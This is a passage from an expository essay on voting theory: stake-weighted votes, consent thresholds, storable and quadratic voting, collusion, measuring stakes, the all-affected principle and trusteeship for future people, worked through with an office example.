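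If the three can vote again next year by simple majority, someone who will lose this year can expect 3.25 by waiting and only 3 by starting now, so they vote to wait. The project starts at once only half the time, and each person's expected gain falls to 6.875. Under a unanimity rule, the same person would vote to start now, because someone would probably block the project next year. Messner and Polborn find that a higher threshold can therefore make people more willing to adopt good projects immediately and less willing to adopt bad ones.

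*Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2024) also finds that groups can wait too long. It describes a railway through two regions, where a firm will build a factory in one region but nobody yet knows which. Both regions may support the railway while either could get the factory, but the loser may withdraw its support once the firm has chosen. In this model, a committee whose two factions must both agree always gathers at least as much information as it should, and sometimes more. A deadline often gives better results.

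These findings concern projects with moderate gains and losses. Messner and Polborn assume that voters are indifferent to risk. Cautious voters who might suffer a ruinous loss would have more reason to wait than the voters they describe. Practice varies even for decisions that are very hard to reverse. Montenegro required 55 per cent of the vote for independence in 2006, whereas the British government took the United Kingdom out of the European Union after a simple majority voted to leave.

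### Consent in proportion to stakes

Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, a preprint, proposes a rule that combines stake weights with an adjustable threshold. A decision has the group's authorization if

Σ s_i c_i ≥ θ Σ s_i

where s_i is the size of person i's stake, c_i is 1 if that person consents and 0 if not, and θ is the share of the total stake that must consent. Both sums run over everyone the decision affects.

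In the original office example, A has a stake of 3 and the other four people have a stake of 1 each. If only A refuses, people with 4/7 of the total stake consent. If only C refuses, the share is 6/7. Any threshold above 4/7 and no higher than 6/7 therefore gives A, and nobody else, a veto. A two-thirds threshold would do this. So would three quarters, but B and C could then block a proposal together, because they hold 2/7 of the stake.

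Farzulla sets θ at 1 in the axiom and treats every lower threshold as a relaxation of it. When θ is 1, every affected person has a veto, whatever the size of their stake. C can block the system over an hour's inconvenience as easily as A can over the loss of most of a job. Farzulla acknowledges that stakes then matter only for deciding who counts as affected. Requiring unanimity therefore removes the proportionality that was the reason for weighting votes. It also brings back the hold-out problem, because if a technology affected millions of people, somebody would almost certainly refuse.

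Refusing a technology can also harm people. Farzulla recognizes that a group that does nothing has still selected a default, and that someone chose the rule behind it. If A objects to deployment and C objects to going without the system, the axiom may leave the group with no option that everyone has authorized. The axiom provides a demanding test of consent, but the group would still need another way to decide.

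Lower thresholds have the opposite weakness, because many small benefits can outweigh a severe harm to one person. Farzulla therefore suggests that if a group regards some rights as non-negotiable, it should exclude any option that violates them before counting consent. The preprint does not derive such rights from the axiom.

Farzulla also argues that consent should have a defined scope and an expiry date. Agreeing to a one-year trial does not authorize permanent use. People who cannot withdraw their consent without undue burden may remain under a system that they no longer accept. A formal veto gives people little influence if an automated system acts before they can object.

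### Extra weight after a defeat

Another way to protect minorities is to give people who lose one vote more influence over the next. In the CRESE working paper *A weighted mechanism for minority voting in sequential voting*, Biard, Diss and Larabi (2026) study two votes on separate projects. People who lose the first vote keep their full weight in the second, while the winners' votes count for only α, a number between 0 and 1. Everyone has an equal vote both times if α is 1, and only the losers decide the second question if α is 0.

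Suppose the five people in the office split three to two in the first vote, and their preferences in the second vote are independent and evenly balanced. Biard and colleagues' formulas give these results for the second vote.

| Weight of first-round winners, α | Chance that a first-round loser loses again | Chance that a first-round winner wins again | Expected number satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
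| 1 | 5/16 | 11/16 | 3.44 |
| 0.7 | 5/16 | 11/16 | 3.44 |
| 0.5 | 4/16 | 10/16 | 3.38 |
| 0 | 4/16 | 8/16 | 3.00 |

Halving the winners' votes lowers a loser's chance of a second defeat from 31 to 25 per cent and satisfies only slightly fewer people overall. Removing the winners' votes gives the losers no further protection and satisfies noticeably fewer people.

Biard and colleagues find that equal votes give the highest expected total if people care only about their own gains from the projects. Some values of α below 1 do equally well, and they recommend choosing one of these as a compromise between majority and minority rule. For five voters, the range starts at about 0.68, but in a group that small, any α above two thirds gives the same results as equal votes, so the compromise doesn't help the losers.

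The ranking can change if people also dislike seeing others lose twice. In the office, halving the winners' votes is worthwhile if a second defeat in a row is more than one and a half times as bad as an ordinary defeat. Cautious people might also choose such a rule to protect themselves. According to Biard and colleagues, Fahrenberger and Gersbach (2010) found that letting only first-round losers vote in the second round improved welfare for decisions with long-term consequences, especially when voters were risk-averse.

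The rule also gives people a reason to lose on purpose. Suppose four people favour the first project, one opposes it, and α is 0.6. One of the four can vote against the project and the other three will still carry it. That person then keeps a full vote in the second round, which raises their chance of winning it from 11/16 to 12/16. But if two people try this, the project fails. Biard and colleagues find that the incentive can disappear if people have a strong enough dislike of seeing others lose repeatedly.

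Extra weight in a later vote depends on how many votes someone has lost, not on how much those losses harmed them. B would receive the same bonus for losing an hour of work as A would for losing most of a job. The bonus would be worth little to A if no later decision mattered as much, and nothing if there were no later decisions.

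## How stakes can be measured, and what happens when they are measured wrongly

Weighted votes help the office only if the group knows that A has the large stake. The group can't find out by asking, because anyone who gains influence by claiming a stake of 3 will do so. In a single yes-or-no decision without payments, no rule can separate honest claims from exaggerated ones.

### Why asking does not work

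Schmitz and Tröger argue that supporters of a proposal would report whatever stake gave it the best chance of passing, so a voting rule that gives people no reason to lie can't give larger claims more weight.

Suppose preferences are independent between people and everyone else reports honestly. Averaged over the others' possible reports, the proposal must then pass with probability c⁺ if a person reports any level of support, and c⁻ if they report any level of opposition. The person's influence is c⁺ − c⁻, regardless of the size of the stake they report.

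The rule can still give some people more influence than others, as long as the reasons are known in advance. *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) shows that the truthful rule with the highest expected total welfare is weighted majority rule, where each person's weight is what they can expect to gain from getting their preferred option. Suppose A's stake is 1 in half of all decisions and 5 in the other half, and only A knows which. The best truthful rule gives A a weight of 3 every time, for an expected total gain of 3.125. If the others could see A's stake, they could vote as equals when it was 1 and let A decide when it was 5, which would raise the total to about 3.44. No truthful rule that treats each decision separately can get that extra 0.31.

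So weights have to be based on facts the group can observe, and they can reflect only how much people in a given situation have at stake on average.

This obstacle is specific to choices between two options, where voters have no middle option to trade for. Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, shows that with three or more options, a truthful rule can use the strength of people's preferences to produce more welfare than any rule based on rankings alone. Someone who ranks a year of testing between launching a system now and never launching it can show how much they value testing by accepting a smaller chance of their favourite in exchange for a larger chance of testing.

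### Using reports without naming anyone

Azrieli and Kim assign weights to particular people, but a group may be unwilling or forbidden to treat its members differently. Azrieli and colleagues give the example of a homeowners' association that must treat all its members alike. They prove that such a group can do no better than count votes when it has two voters, but can sometimes use reported stakes when it has three or more.

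Their example is again the reform from which two people would each gain 10 or lose 100 and a third would gain or lose 1. Requiring unanimity gives an expected gain of 21/8, while their own rule gives 5. It adopts the reform in four cases:

- Everyone reports a gain.
- The reports are 10, 10 and −1.
- The reports are 1, 1 and −100.
- All three reports are −100.

The rule does not depend on who made which report, yet the people with large stakes have all the influence. The reform has a one-half chance of passing if one of them reports a gain, and no chance if that person reports a loss. The chance is one quarter whatever the third person reports.

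In the last case, the third person no longer has a reason to exaggerate. If this person opposes the reform and honestly reports −1, the reform passes when the other two would both gain, which has a probability of one quarter. Claiming −100 would block it in that case, but would make it pass when the other two would both lose 100, which is just as likely.

This balance depends on everyone knowing the exact probabilities. Suppose the third person favours the reform but thinks that each of the others has a 60 per cent chance of losing from it. Reporting this honestly gives the reform a 16 per cent chance of passing, while claiming to lose 100 gives it 36 per cent. The third person therefore lies, and the reform passes exactly when the other two would each lose 100. Azrieli and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is very sensitive to the probabilities. If honesty had to be each person's best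 choice whatever the others did, no rule could use the reported stakes.

### Making people choose between decisions

People have a reason to admit that a stake is small if they must give up something to claim a large one, such as influence over another decision. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote about the "problem of intensity" in 1956 and doubted that any practical arrangement could let an intense minority defeat an indifferent majority, partly because nobody can observe intensity. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) describes storable votes and quadratic voting as possible answers to Dahl.

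In 2005 the economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes, a system in which people receive a stock of votes and decide how many to cast on each issue. Casella and Gelman (2008), in *A Simple Scheme to Improve the Efficiency of Referenda*, study a version for large electorates that vote on several unrelated proposals at once. Each voter has one ordinary vote on every proposal and a single bonus vote to add to any one of them. If the proposals are about equally likely to pass, a self-interested voter will cast the bonus vote where they have most at stake, because it helps them most there.

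The improvement is modest when supporters and opponents feel equally strongly on average. With four proposals, a bonus vote that counts as one ordinary vote, and stakes spread evenly between zero and some maximum, Casella and Gelman's formulas imply that the scheme's advantage over tossing a coin is about 6 per cent larger than majority rule's. If the bonus vote counted as four ordinary votes, the advantage would be about 2 per cent smaller than majority rule's, because voters would lose too much influence over the other three proposals.

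The scheme does better when nobody knows beforehand how popular each proposal will be. If k is the number of proposals, θ the value of the bonus vote, a a voter's average stake and b their average largest stake, its advantage over a coin toss is larger than majority rule's by a factor of

(ka + θb) / (a(k + θ))

With four proposals and the same stakes, a is 0.5 and b is 0.8, so the factor is 1.12. The factor is always above 1 when stakes vary, no matter how much weight the bonus vote has.

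Bonus votes matter most when an electorate is evenly divided and one side cares more than the other. Majority rule is then almost equally likely to choose either side, while bonus votes tend to favour the side with more at stake. This benefit doesn't disappear as the electorate grows.

Using storable votes perfectly requires hard calculations, but people may not need to make them. *Storable votes*, a Columbia University research project page, reports laboratory experiments in which participants did not follow the theoretically best strategy but did cast more votes when they cared more. The groups achieved almost as much as theory predicted.

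In 2007, Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein described linked decisions, which use a stricter budget. People say how important each of many similar decisions is to them, but their answers as a whole must match the pattern the group expects. Suppose everyone in the office is known to have a stake of 3 in a fifth of all decisions and 1 in the rest. Over 100 decisions, each person must then claim a stake of 3 exactly 20 times. Claiming a 3 on a minor decision leaves one fewer for an important one, so people have a reason to save those claims for decisions that matter to them.

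The true number of important decisions will typically differ from 20 by about 4, so some claims will be false. Over 10,000 decisions, it will typically differ from the expected 2,000 by only about 40, a much smaller share. Jackson and Sonnenschein proved that the welfare lost in this way disappears as the number of decisions grows. But Casella and Gelman point out that designing the menu of permitted answers is complicated and requires detailed knowledge of people's preferences.

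Neither scheme helps with an isolated decision. Everyone would cast their bonus vote on the only proposal available, and a quota for large claims wouldn't force anyone to choose where to make them. An equal budget doesn't help A either if A has three times as much at stake in every decision. A would have no reason to favour one decision over another, and would spread votes as thinly as everyone else.

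### Quadratic voting

In quadratic voting, k votes cost k², as in the bidding scheme in *One Man, One Bid*. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) analyses a version in which a large group makes one yes-or-no decision and its members pay for votes with money.

Suppose one more vote raises a person's chance of getting their way by p. Someone with a stake of s gains 2s when the result changes in their favour, so that vote is worth 2ps to them. After buying k votes, the next small fraction of a vote costs 2k per vote. They therefore keep buying until 2k equals 2ps, which gives

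k = ps

If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to their stakes. A would buy three times as many votes as each colleague and pay nine times as much. If each vote instead had a fixed price, anyone who valued a vote at more than that price would buy as many as they could afford, and everyone else would buy none.

In fact, p is not quite the same for everyone, but Lalley and Weyl show that in a large group it is nearly the same for most voters, provided that people's stakes are independent and everyone knows how they are distributed. The welfare lost through wrong decisions then approaches zero as the group grows. When most of the total stake is on one side, that side may buy few votes because it expects to win, and a single unusually passionate opponent can sometimes buy enough to reverse the result. The chance that a group of N people contains such an opponent is roughly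 proportional to 1/N.

Using money makes quadratic voting suitable for a single decision but distorts its measurement of stakes. Suppose A has three times as much at stake as each of the other voters, but a pound also matters three times as much to A because A is poorer. A will then buy only as many votes as each of them. Flanigan and colleagues warn that monetary schemes may therefore fail to measure stakes at all.

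A group can remove the effect of wealth by giving everyone the same number of credits to spend on votes across several decisions. Someone with 100 credits and stakes of 3 and 1 in two decisions would spend 90 credits on the first and 10 on the second, casting about 9.5 and 3.2 votes, the square roots of the credits spent. Someone with stakes of 30 and 10 would do the same. Credits therefore show which decisions matter most to each person, but not which people have most at stake. In a single yes-or-no decision, everyone would spend all 100 credits and cast ten votes. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that with one credit and one election, the scheme is the same as one person, one vote.

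Flanigan and colleagues suggest choosing which issues to put to a vote together so that everyone has about the same total stake. For example, a city voting on public transport could give due weight to people without cars by putting road repairs on the same ballot, since drivers care more about potholes. But some drivers also live next to planned bus stops and would have a large stake in both votes. Balancing their total may require adding another issue, which could upset the balance for others.

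*Efficient Voting with Penalties* considers punishing voters instead of making them pay for influence. A group could, for example, make people queue for an hour to earn an extra vote. Unlike money, which the group can return to its members, the hour is lost, and people with little free time are at a disadvantage. Another option is to let people trade votes, but Casella and Sanchez cite a result that in a large electorate, a competitive market in votes followed by majority voting produces less welfare than majority voting alone.

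### Collusion and false identities

Georgescu and colleagues consider collusion the most worrying weakness of quadratic voting. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, a group can buy votes more cheaply if its members share the purchases. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) gives the example of two voters who care about different projects. If each voter spends 100 credits on their own project, each project receives ten votes. If each voter instead spends 50 credits on each project, each project receives 7.07 votes from each voter, or about 14.1 in total. Both voters gain 41 per cent more influence without spending more.

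Under quadratic voting, one person can gain many extra votes by pretending to be many people. Someone who divides 100 credits between 100 false identities can cast 100 votes instead of ten. This makes the system hard to use in blockchain projects, where a person can usually hold tokens in any number of anonymous accounts.

A comment in *Quadratic voting and collusion*, an online discussion, argues that if people can sell their votes, influence again goes to whoever has the most money. To prevent this, votes would have to be so private that people couldn't prove how they had voted. The blog post *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* adds that quadratic voting could make control over the agenda more important. Someone who chose the issues could, for instance, include a proposal that threatened their opponents, to make them use up their credits voting against it.

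How much damage collusion would do is uncertain. Weyl's *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (2015) used approximations instead of full proofs to study collusion and unusual voter behaviour. Georgescu and colleagues summarise his later work as showing that the scheme is somewhat robust to certain kinds of collusion and fraud. They also argue that people are less likely to collude if nobody will join a coalition that raises their own costs.

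### How well these schemes work

Casella and Sanchez tested bonus votes and a simplified form of quadratic voting on real political questions. In May 2016 they recruited 647 Californians through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants said how they would vote on four propositions that campaigners were preparing for that November's ballot. The propositions concerned bilingual education, reporting undocumented immigrants, teacher tenure and public votes on infrastructure bonds. Each participant then divided 100 points among the propositions according to how important they considered each one.

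After data cleaning, 306 participants had received one bonus vote and 313 had used the simplified quadratic scheme, which let them cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each or one worth 2. To encourage participants to take their choices seriously, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any proposition that passed.

Neither scheme changed the result on any of the four propositions. The immigration proposition had the closest vote, failing by 136 to 130 under majority rule and by 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. To estimate what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group of participants. They measured what share of the possible gain over random decisions each rule achieved, and averaged the results over four assumptions about how people would use their votes.

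| | Bonus vote | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|
| Samples in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
| Share of possible gain under majority rule | 71% | 94% |
| Share of possible gain under the new scheme | 85% | 98% |

The two columns come from different participants, which explains why majority rule did so much better in one than in the other. The average gains over majority rule were not statistically significant. When the simulations used participants' actual voting choices, minority victories lowered total welfare in 28 per cent of the samples where they occurred under bonus votes, and in 36 per cent under quadratic voting.

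Some of these mistakes may reflect how people used their votes. Only 74 per cent cast the bonus vote on the proposition they had rated most important. Under the quadratic scheme, 40 per cent chose the single heavy vote, although their own ratings implied that only 24 per cent should have.

By giving everyone 100 points, the experiment also assumed that everyone had the same total stakes. It suggests that people will move votes towards their own priorities, but it can't show whether either scheme would give enough influence to someone with far more at stake than everyone else.

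Surveys provide evidence on the narrower question of whether a limited budget helps people express how much they care. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) randomly assigned American respondents to one of three questionnaires. One used ordinary agree-or-disagree scales, another added questions about personal importance, and the third gave people a quadratic budget. The researchers found that both the importance questions and the quadratic budget identified people who cared enough to act on their opinions better than the ordinary scales did.

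Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) compared survey answers with what people said they would donate to different causes if they won $35. Answers given with a quadratic budget matched these donations more closely than answers on ordinary scales did, especially when the budget was medium or large. These results are encouraging, but respondents had little reason to lie. The success of plain importance questions in a survey is weak evidence of how people would answer them if a higher number gave them more votes.

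### Observable signs of a large stake

For a one-off decision, the remaining option is to base weights on facts such as where people live, their work, their age or their exposure to a particular harm. People near a planned factory will breathe more of its smoke, and a 20-year-old will probably live with a permanent change for longer than an 80-year-old. Flanigan and colleagues mention people with weakened immune systems in decisions about masks, wheelchair users in decisions about ramps, and people who can't afford a car in decisions about public transport.

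Such facts only have to indicate people's stakes correctly on average, because Azrieli and Kim's result calls for weights equal to expected stakes. If half of the people in an occupation have a stake of 5 and the other half a stake of 1, and nobody can tell them apart, everyone in that occupation should have a weight of 3.

A useful sign of someone's stake must also be hard to fake. Age is difficult to change, but an address may be easy to register. If the extra influence is worth more than the trouble of registering, an address is little better as evidence than a person's own claim to have a large stake. Biard and colleagues propose weights for people who lost the previous vote. This avoids guesswork because everyone can check who lost, but people can vote against their own interests to qualify.

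Someone also has to decide which signs count and how much. In the office, a weight of 3 would raise A's expected gain by 1.5 per decision if A received it, or C's by 0.5 if C did, so both have a reason to lobby for it. A has more to gain, but C may be richer, better organised or on better terms with whoever sets the weights. The same advantages can help an industry present itself as the group with the most to lose.

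Letting the group vote on the weights doesn't solve this problem. With equal votes, B, C, D and E would refuse A any extra weight. With weighted votes, the group would first need to agree on the weights for that vote. An independent body could set the weights, but somebody would have to appoint it, and it might depend on data from the organisation making the proposal. A formula is harder to manipulate if the group adopts it before anyone knows which proposals will come up.

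Posner and Weyl argue in *Voting Squared* that weighted voting, supermajority rules and judicially protected rights have all done a poor job of protecting people with strong interests, and they propose quadratic voting instead. A milder way to give such people extra influence is to give them a larger part in discussion, without extra votes. Flanigan and colleagues describe a deliberative poll in Australia on reconciliation between Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. Because Indigenous people are a small part of the population, the organisers over-represented them in some discussion groups, which gave them more opportunity to persuade others.

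### Giving the weight to the wrong person

Suppose the office tries to identify the person with a stake of 3 but chooses C by mistake. C now has a weight of 3 and everyone else, including A, has a weight of 1. C gets the preferred result in 15 out of 16 decisions and each of the others in 9 out of 16. The expected total gain is

3 × 1/8 + 1 × 7/8 + 3 × 1/8 = 1.625

The terms are the expected gains of A, of C, and of the other three together. This is worse than equal votes, which give 2.625.

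The extra weight matters only when C has exactly one ally. If that ally is A, the two have a combined stake of 4 against the other three people's 3, so letting them win is an improvement. But three times out of four the ally is someone else, and two people with a combined stake of 2 defeat three people with a combined stake of 5.

The table also shows what happens if the office gives the chosen person a weight of 5, which lets them decide everything alone.

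| Who gets the extra weight | Expected total with a weight of 3 | Expected total with a weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A, who has the large stake | 3.125 | 3 |
| One of the other four | 1.625 | 1 |
| Nobody | 2.625 | 2.625 |

Exaggerating A's stake costs only 0.125, while choosing the wrong person costs 1.5. If the office chooses correctly with probability q, a weight of 3 is better than equal votes when

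3.125q + 1.625(1 − q) > 2.625

This requires q to be more than 2/3. With a weight of 5, the office would have to be right more than 81 per cent of the time. Drawing lots would be right only a fifth of the time.

The required accuracy falls as the true difference in stakes grows. If A's stake is s and the chosen person has a weight of 3, the office must be right with a probability above

(s + 1) / (3(s − 1))

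This is 50 per cent when s is 5 and about 41 per cent when s is 10. When s is 2, the weight can't improve on equal votes even if the office always chooses correctly.

A group can avoid most of the damage by weighting each person's vote by their expected stake, which takes uncertainty into account. Suppose the office is 60 per cent sure that A is the person with a stake of 3. A's expected stake is then 2.2, and each of the others has an expected stake of 1.2. A and one ally still can't outvote the other three, so every decision goes the same way as with equal votes. A's extra weight can change a decision only when the office is more than two thirds sure, because only then do A and one ally have a larger combined expected stake than the other three.

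Cautious weights can help more in a large group, where even small differences in weight sometimes change the result. Suppose one person in five has a stake of 3, the rest have stakes of 1, and preferences are independent and evenly balanced. If the group gives a weight of 3 to a fifth of its members and 1 to everyone else, it does better than with equal votes only if more than about 57 per cent of that fifth really have the large stake. If only half of them do, these weights lower the expected gain by about 2.5 per cent compared with equal votes. Giving the same people a weight of 1.6, which is the ratio of their expected stake to everyone else's, raises it by about 2.3 per cent.

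This protection depends on the group knowing how often it makes mistakes. If it thinks it identifies the right people 90 per cent of the time but does so only half the time, it will choose weights that are too large.

### Equal votes as the default

A group can give everyone an equal vote without believing that their stakes are equal. If it has no evidence about who has more at stake, everyone's expected stake is the same, so their votes should have the same weight. Even evidence that points to a particular person can be too weak to justify a different result, as when the office is 60 per cent sure about A. It is therefore prudent to use equal votes by default until someone can show that a proposed sign identifies people with large stakes often enough.

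Passing that test may not make weights worthwhile. If the office identifies A correctly 80 per cent of the time, a weight of 3 gives an expected total of 2.825, which is 0.2 more than equal votes. That gain is only 0.04 per person per decision, and it has to justify the money and effort spent on measuring stakes and on any lobbying over the weights. Equal and weighted votes also produce the same result in three quarters of the office's decisions. *One person, one weight* finds even closer agreement when weights are based on competence instead of stakes, with the best weighted rule almost always choosing the same option as a simple majority.

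The default is much weaker when a small group has a lot to lose and its members all want the same thing. In the Cambridge housing example, ten of every hundred residents were renters with 100 at stake each, and the other 90 were homeowners with 1 each. Suppose the city gives a weight of 100 to ten people, but only six of them are renters. The proposal still passes, by 604 to 486. If only five are renters, it fails by 585 to 505, as it would with equal votes. Mistakes in the weights can't make that decision worse than equal votes would, and even moderately accurate weights would save the renters' homes.

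## Whether influence in proportion to stakes is fair

Even if the office could measure everyone's stake perfectly and at no cost, A would struggle to persuade the other four that weighted votes serve their interests, because the weights lower their expected gains. A could argue instead that they owe A the extra weight. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle that power should be proportional to stakes would support this claim.

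They don't think the principle is self-evident. They base it on equal respect, autonomy and good outcomes.

Many democrats argue that equal respect requires equal power. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, for example, holds that because people's interests deserve equal consideration, everyone should have equal power over matters they can only settle together. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that this follows only if stakes are roughly equal. If A may lose most of a job and C may lose an hour, equal votes give C's hour as much weight as A's job. They also think a system can treat people equally while showing all of them little respect. A country that settled every local question by national vote would give each citizen the same power, but no town would control its own affairs.

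The argument from autonomy starts with decisions that concern only one person. People have the most control over their own lives when they make such decisions alone. Giving more power to those most affected extends the same idea to decisions that concern several people. Equal power over every decision would also make people equally autonomous, but each would have very little autonomy.

Berndt Rasmussen gives an example in which everyone would be better off with weighted votes. A pub's customers vote on whether to show golf or football, whether to charge an entrance fee in return for cheaper drinks, and whether to allow smoking. A third of them desperately want football, another third strongly oppose the fee, and the rest are allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two thirds mildly prefer the opposite. With equal votes, each group loses on the question that matters most to it, and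 nobody comes to the pub that night.

Suppose each group has a stake of 5 in its own question and 1 in each of the others. Every group ends up worse off by 3 under equal votes and better off by 3 under weighted votes. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, describe a similar case and conclude that weights give people more power over their own lives. But this case is easy because the large stakes are evenly shared. If one group has the large stake in every decision, weighted votes give it control at the others' expense.

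The argument from good outcomes relies on the theorem that weighted majority rule chooses the option with the greatest total benefit. Berndt Rasmussen also bases her case for weighted majority rule on the common good. She argues that this case holds for different accounts of the common good and doesn't require voters to be purely self-interested.

### Equal votes as a special case

If everyone has the same stake, votes in proportion to stakes are equal votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think citizens have roughly comparable stakes in important national elections, so they accept one person, one vote there. They apply the same principle to individual rights. Each person is the only one with a stake in what they believe, so they should have all the power over it. On this view, a majority that dictates someone's beliefs violates democracy as well as liberty.

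Saunders agrees that a system with unequal votes can be democratic, as long as its decisions respond to the wishes of all its members. For example, if people's influence should match their stakes and a decision affects women more than men, women should have more influence, but men should still have some. He thinks inequality threatens democracy when some people effectively have no influence.

Proportional weights can have that effect. When A's stake in the office was 10, the other four could vote but could never change the result. Yet the proportionality principle implies that everyone with a stake should have some power. The office could solve this by drawing one ballot at random, which Saunders notes is compatible with giving some people more votes. A's ballot would then have a 10/14 chance of deciding the matter, and each of the others would have a 1/14 chance. Giving everyone some influence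 in this way would reduce the expected total gain from 10 under weighted majority rule to about 7.4, which is still more than the 5.25 expected under equal votes.

### Who belongs in the electorate

Before a group can weight votes, it must decide who may vote. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* asks whether the right to take part should belong to the people a decision affects or to those who must obey the resulting rules.

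The first answer is the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in the Roman emperor Justinian's law code that what touches all similarly must be approved by all. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it had awkward consequences. Neighbours might need to vote in different groups on schools and on planning, and people in Latin America could claim a vote in United States elections because those elections profoundly affect their countries.

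Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat the boundary problem as part of the question of weights. Excluding people gives them a weight of zero, which is right only if they have no stake. Local residents should therefore decide local matters, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey favour some kind of world government for decisions that affect the whole world.

The result of a vote can depend on where the boundary of the electorate is drawn. In 2006, as Berndt Rasmussen recounts, the City of Stockholm held an advisory referendum on making a congestion tax permanent, and about 53 per cent of valid votes were in favour. Many people who drove into the city from elsewhere had no vote. Fourteen municipalities in the surrounding county held their own referendums, in which about 60 per cent voted against. If all the votes had been added together, about 52.5 per cent would have been against the tax. The Swedish government,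 which introduced the tax in 2007, claimed the right to decide because the matter affected the whole nation.

Weighted votes would have let Stockholm count commuters' votes for less than residents' votes, instead of ignoring them or counting them equally. Going by the percentages, the tax would still have won if each vote from outside the city had counted for less than about two fifths of a city vote. But both sides could then have argued about whether a weight of two fifths was too high or too low.

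The main alternative to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people whom a state can compel to obey its decisions. This makes the electorate easier to identify, but it leaves out people in other countries whom those decisions may harm. Fung and Gray take an example from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some regions a milder climate but causing worse storms in others. Even if every American voted on the project, the people it affected in other countries would have no say.

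A common objection to the all-affected principle is that it would let everyone vote on almost everything. In *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, Warren (2024) replies that only essential interests should count, meaning people's interests in developing their abilities and governing their own lives, so failing to get a cinema ticket would not qualify. He also argues that people can have influence without a vote, for example through public hearings, legal rights or organisations that represent them. This makes the principle more workable, but it may leave people who are seriously affected with less influence than a vote would give them.

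The principle can also apply inside private organisations. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that employees still need a say even if they are free to leave, because people often lose a lot by leaving a job. They think the option of leaving can strengthen people's influence but usually can't replace a voice in the decision.

### Competence and discussion

People who accept extra votes for high stakes might also want to give extra votes to those who understand an issue best. John Stuart Mill proposed giving educated people several votes because he thought they would judge public questions better and more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject extra votes for knowledge because an expert may know whether a policy will achieve its aim without understanding other people's interests or wanting to advance them. They also argue that knowledge alone gives nobody the right to represent others.

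The argument from good outcomes is harder to separate from competence than the arguments from equal respect and autonomy. Suppose A has a stake of 3 but has only a 60 per cent chance of recognising which option is better for them, while the others always know. Following A's ballot brings A an expected gain of 3 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4, or 0.6. Following C's ballot brings C a gain of 1. To maximise total welfare, the group should therefore give A less weight than C, even though A has three times as much at stake. The other two arguments may still favour giving A the larger weight.

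Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let experts have extra influence through discussion. If others accept an expert's good reasons after thinking them over, they are still using their own votes. But ideally, a group would eliminate or offset influence gained through charisma, manipulation, threats or bribes, though Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that this is often impractical.

They also mention Christiano's proposal that every option should have an equal voice in public discussion, which they regard as independent of how a group distributes votes. The office could give supporters and opponents half an hour each, then count the votes with weights of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The equal hearing would help people form their preferences and compare the options, and the weights would determine how much each preference counted.

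The philosopher David Estlund favours nearly the opposite combination. In *Political Quality* (2000), he accepts equal voting rights but thinks some people should be able to have more influence on debate if this leads to more discussion and better decisions. He observes that no democratic theorist he knows of regrets the extra influence people gain by offering good reasons. Equal respect therefore can't require everyone to have equal influence of every kind. But this doesn't show that votes should be unequal, because people can reject an argument that doesn't convince them but can't refuse to be outvoted.

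### Trustees for children and future people

Some people with large stakes can't vote for themselves. Brighouse and Fleurbaey say the proportionality principle rests on a more basic one, that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. They argue that people should represent themselves whenever they can, and that trustees should use the remaining power on behalf of those who can't.

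They would give young people more rights as they reached certain ages, since age is a rough but publicly defensible sign of competence. They would make no distinctions among adults above a minimum level of competence, partly because publicly ranking people would humiliate those at the bottom. They also think that taking the vote away from criminals is usually unjustified, because prisoners still have a stake in many political decisions.

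Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let the whole electorate act as trustee for children on the main political questions, rather than automatically give parents extra votes. They argue that parents may know what their own child needs today but have no special insight into children's long-term political interests. They think the case for a trustee electorate is even stronger for future generations.

Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025), in *What Is Voting For?*, describe a proposal by the legal scholar Nicholas Stephanopoulos to give young adults' votes more weight, on the grounds that their political preferences help predict those that today's children will have. Unlike a share for the whole electorate, this would shift power between age groups.

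Sharing the trustees' power equally reduces the relative influence of people with large stakes. Suppose future employees have a combined stake of 10 in the office's decision, and each of the five current employees gets an extra weight of 2 to use on behalf of those future employees. The weights rise from 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 to 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3. A and B now have 8 against the other three people's 9, so the office deploys the system.

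If the trustees consider only their own interests, the extra weight does nothing for future employees and dilutes A's protection. The larger the stakes of future people, the closer the weights come to equal votes. For decisions with very long-lasting effects, making voters trustees in this way would therefore be almost the same as giving everyone one vote.

### Rival ways of weighting votes

People who accept the all-affected principle disagree about how to turn stakes into votes. Angell and Huseby defend their Independent Proportionality Criterion, under which a person's share of the votes on a decision should equal their share of the total effect on everyone's interests, whatever votes they have on other decisions.

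Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, question whether dual citizens should vote in two countries, and argue that everyone should have equal power over the world through voting. They would give each person a fixed amount of voting power to divide between all the decisions that affect them.

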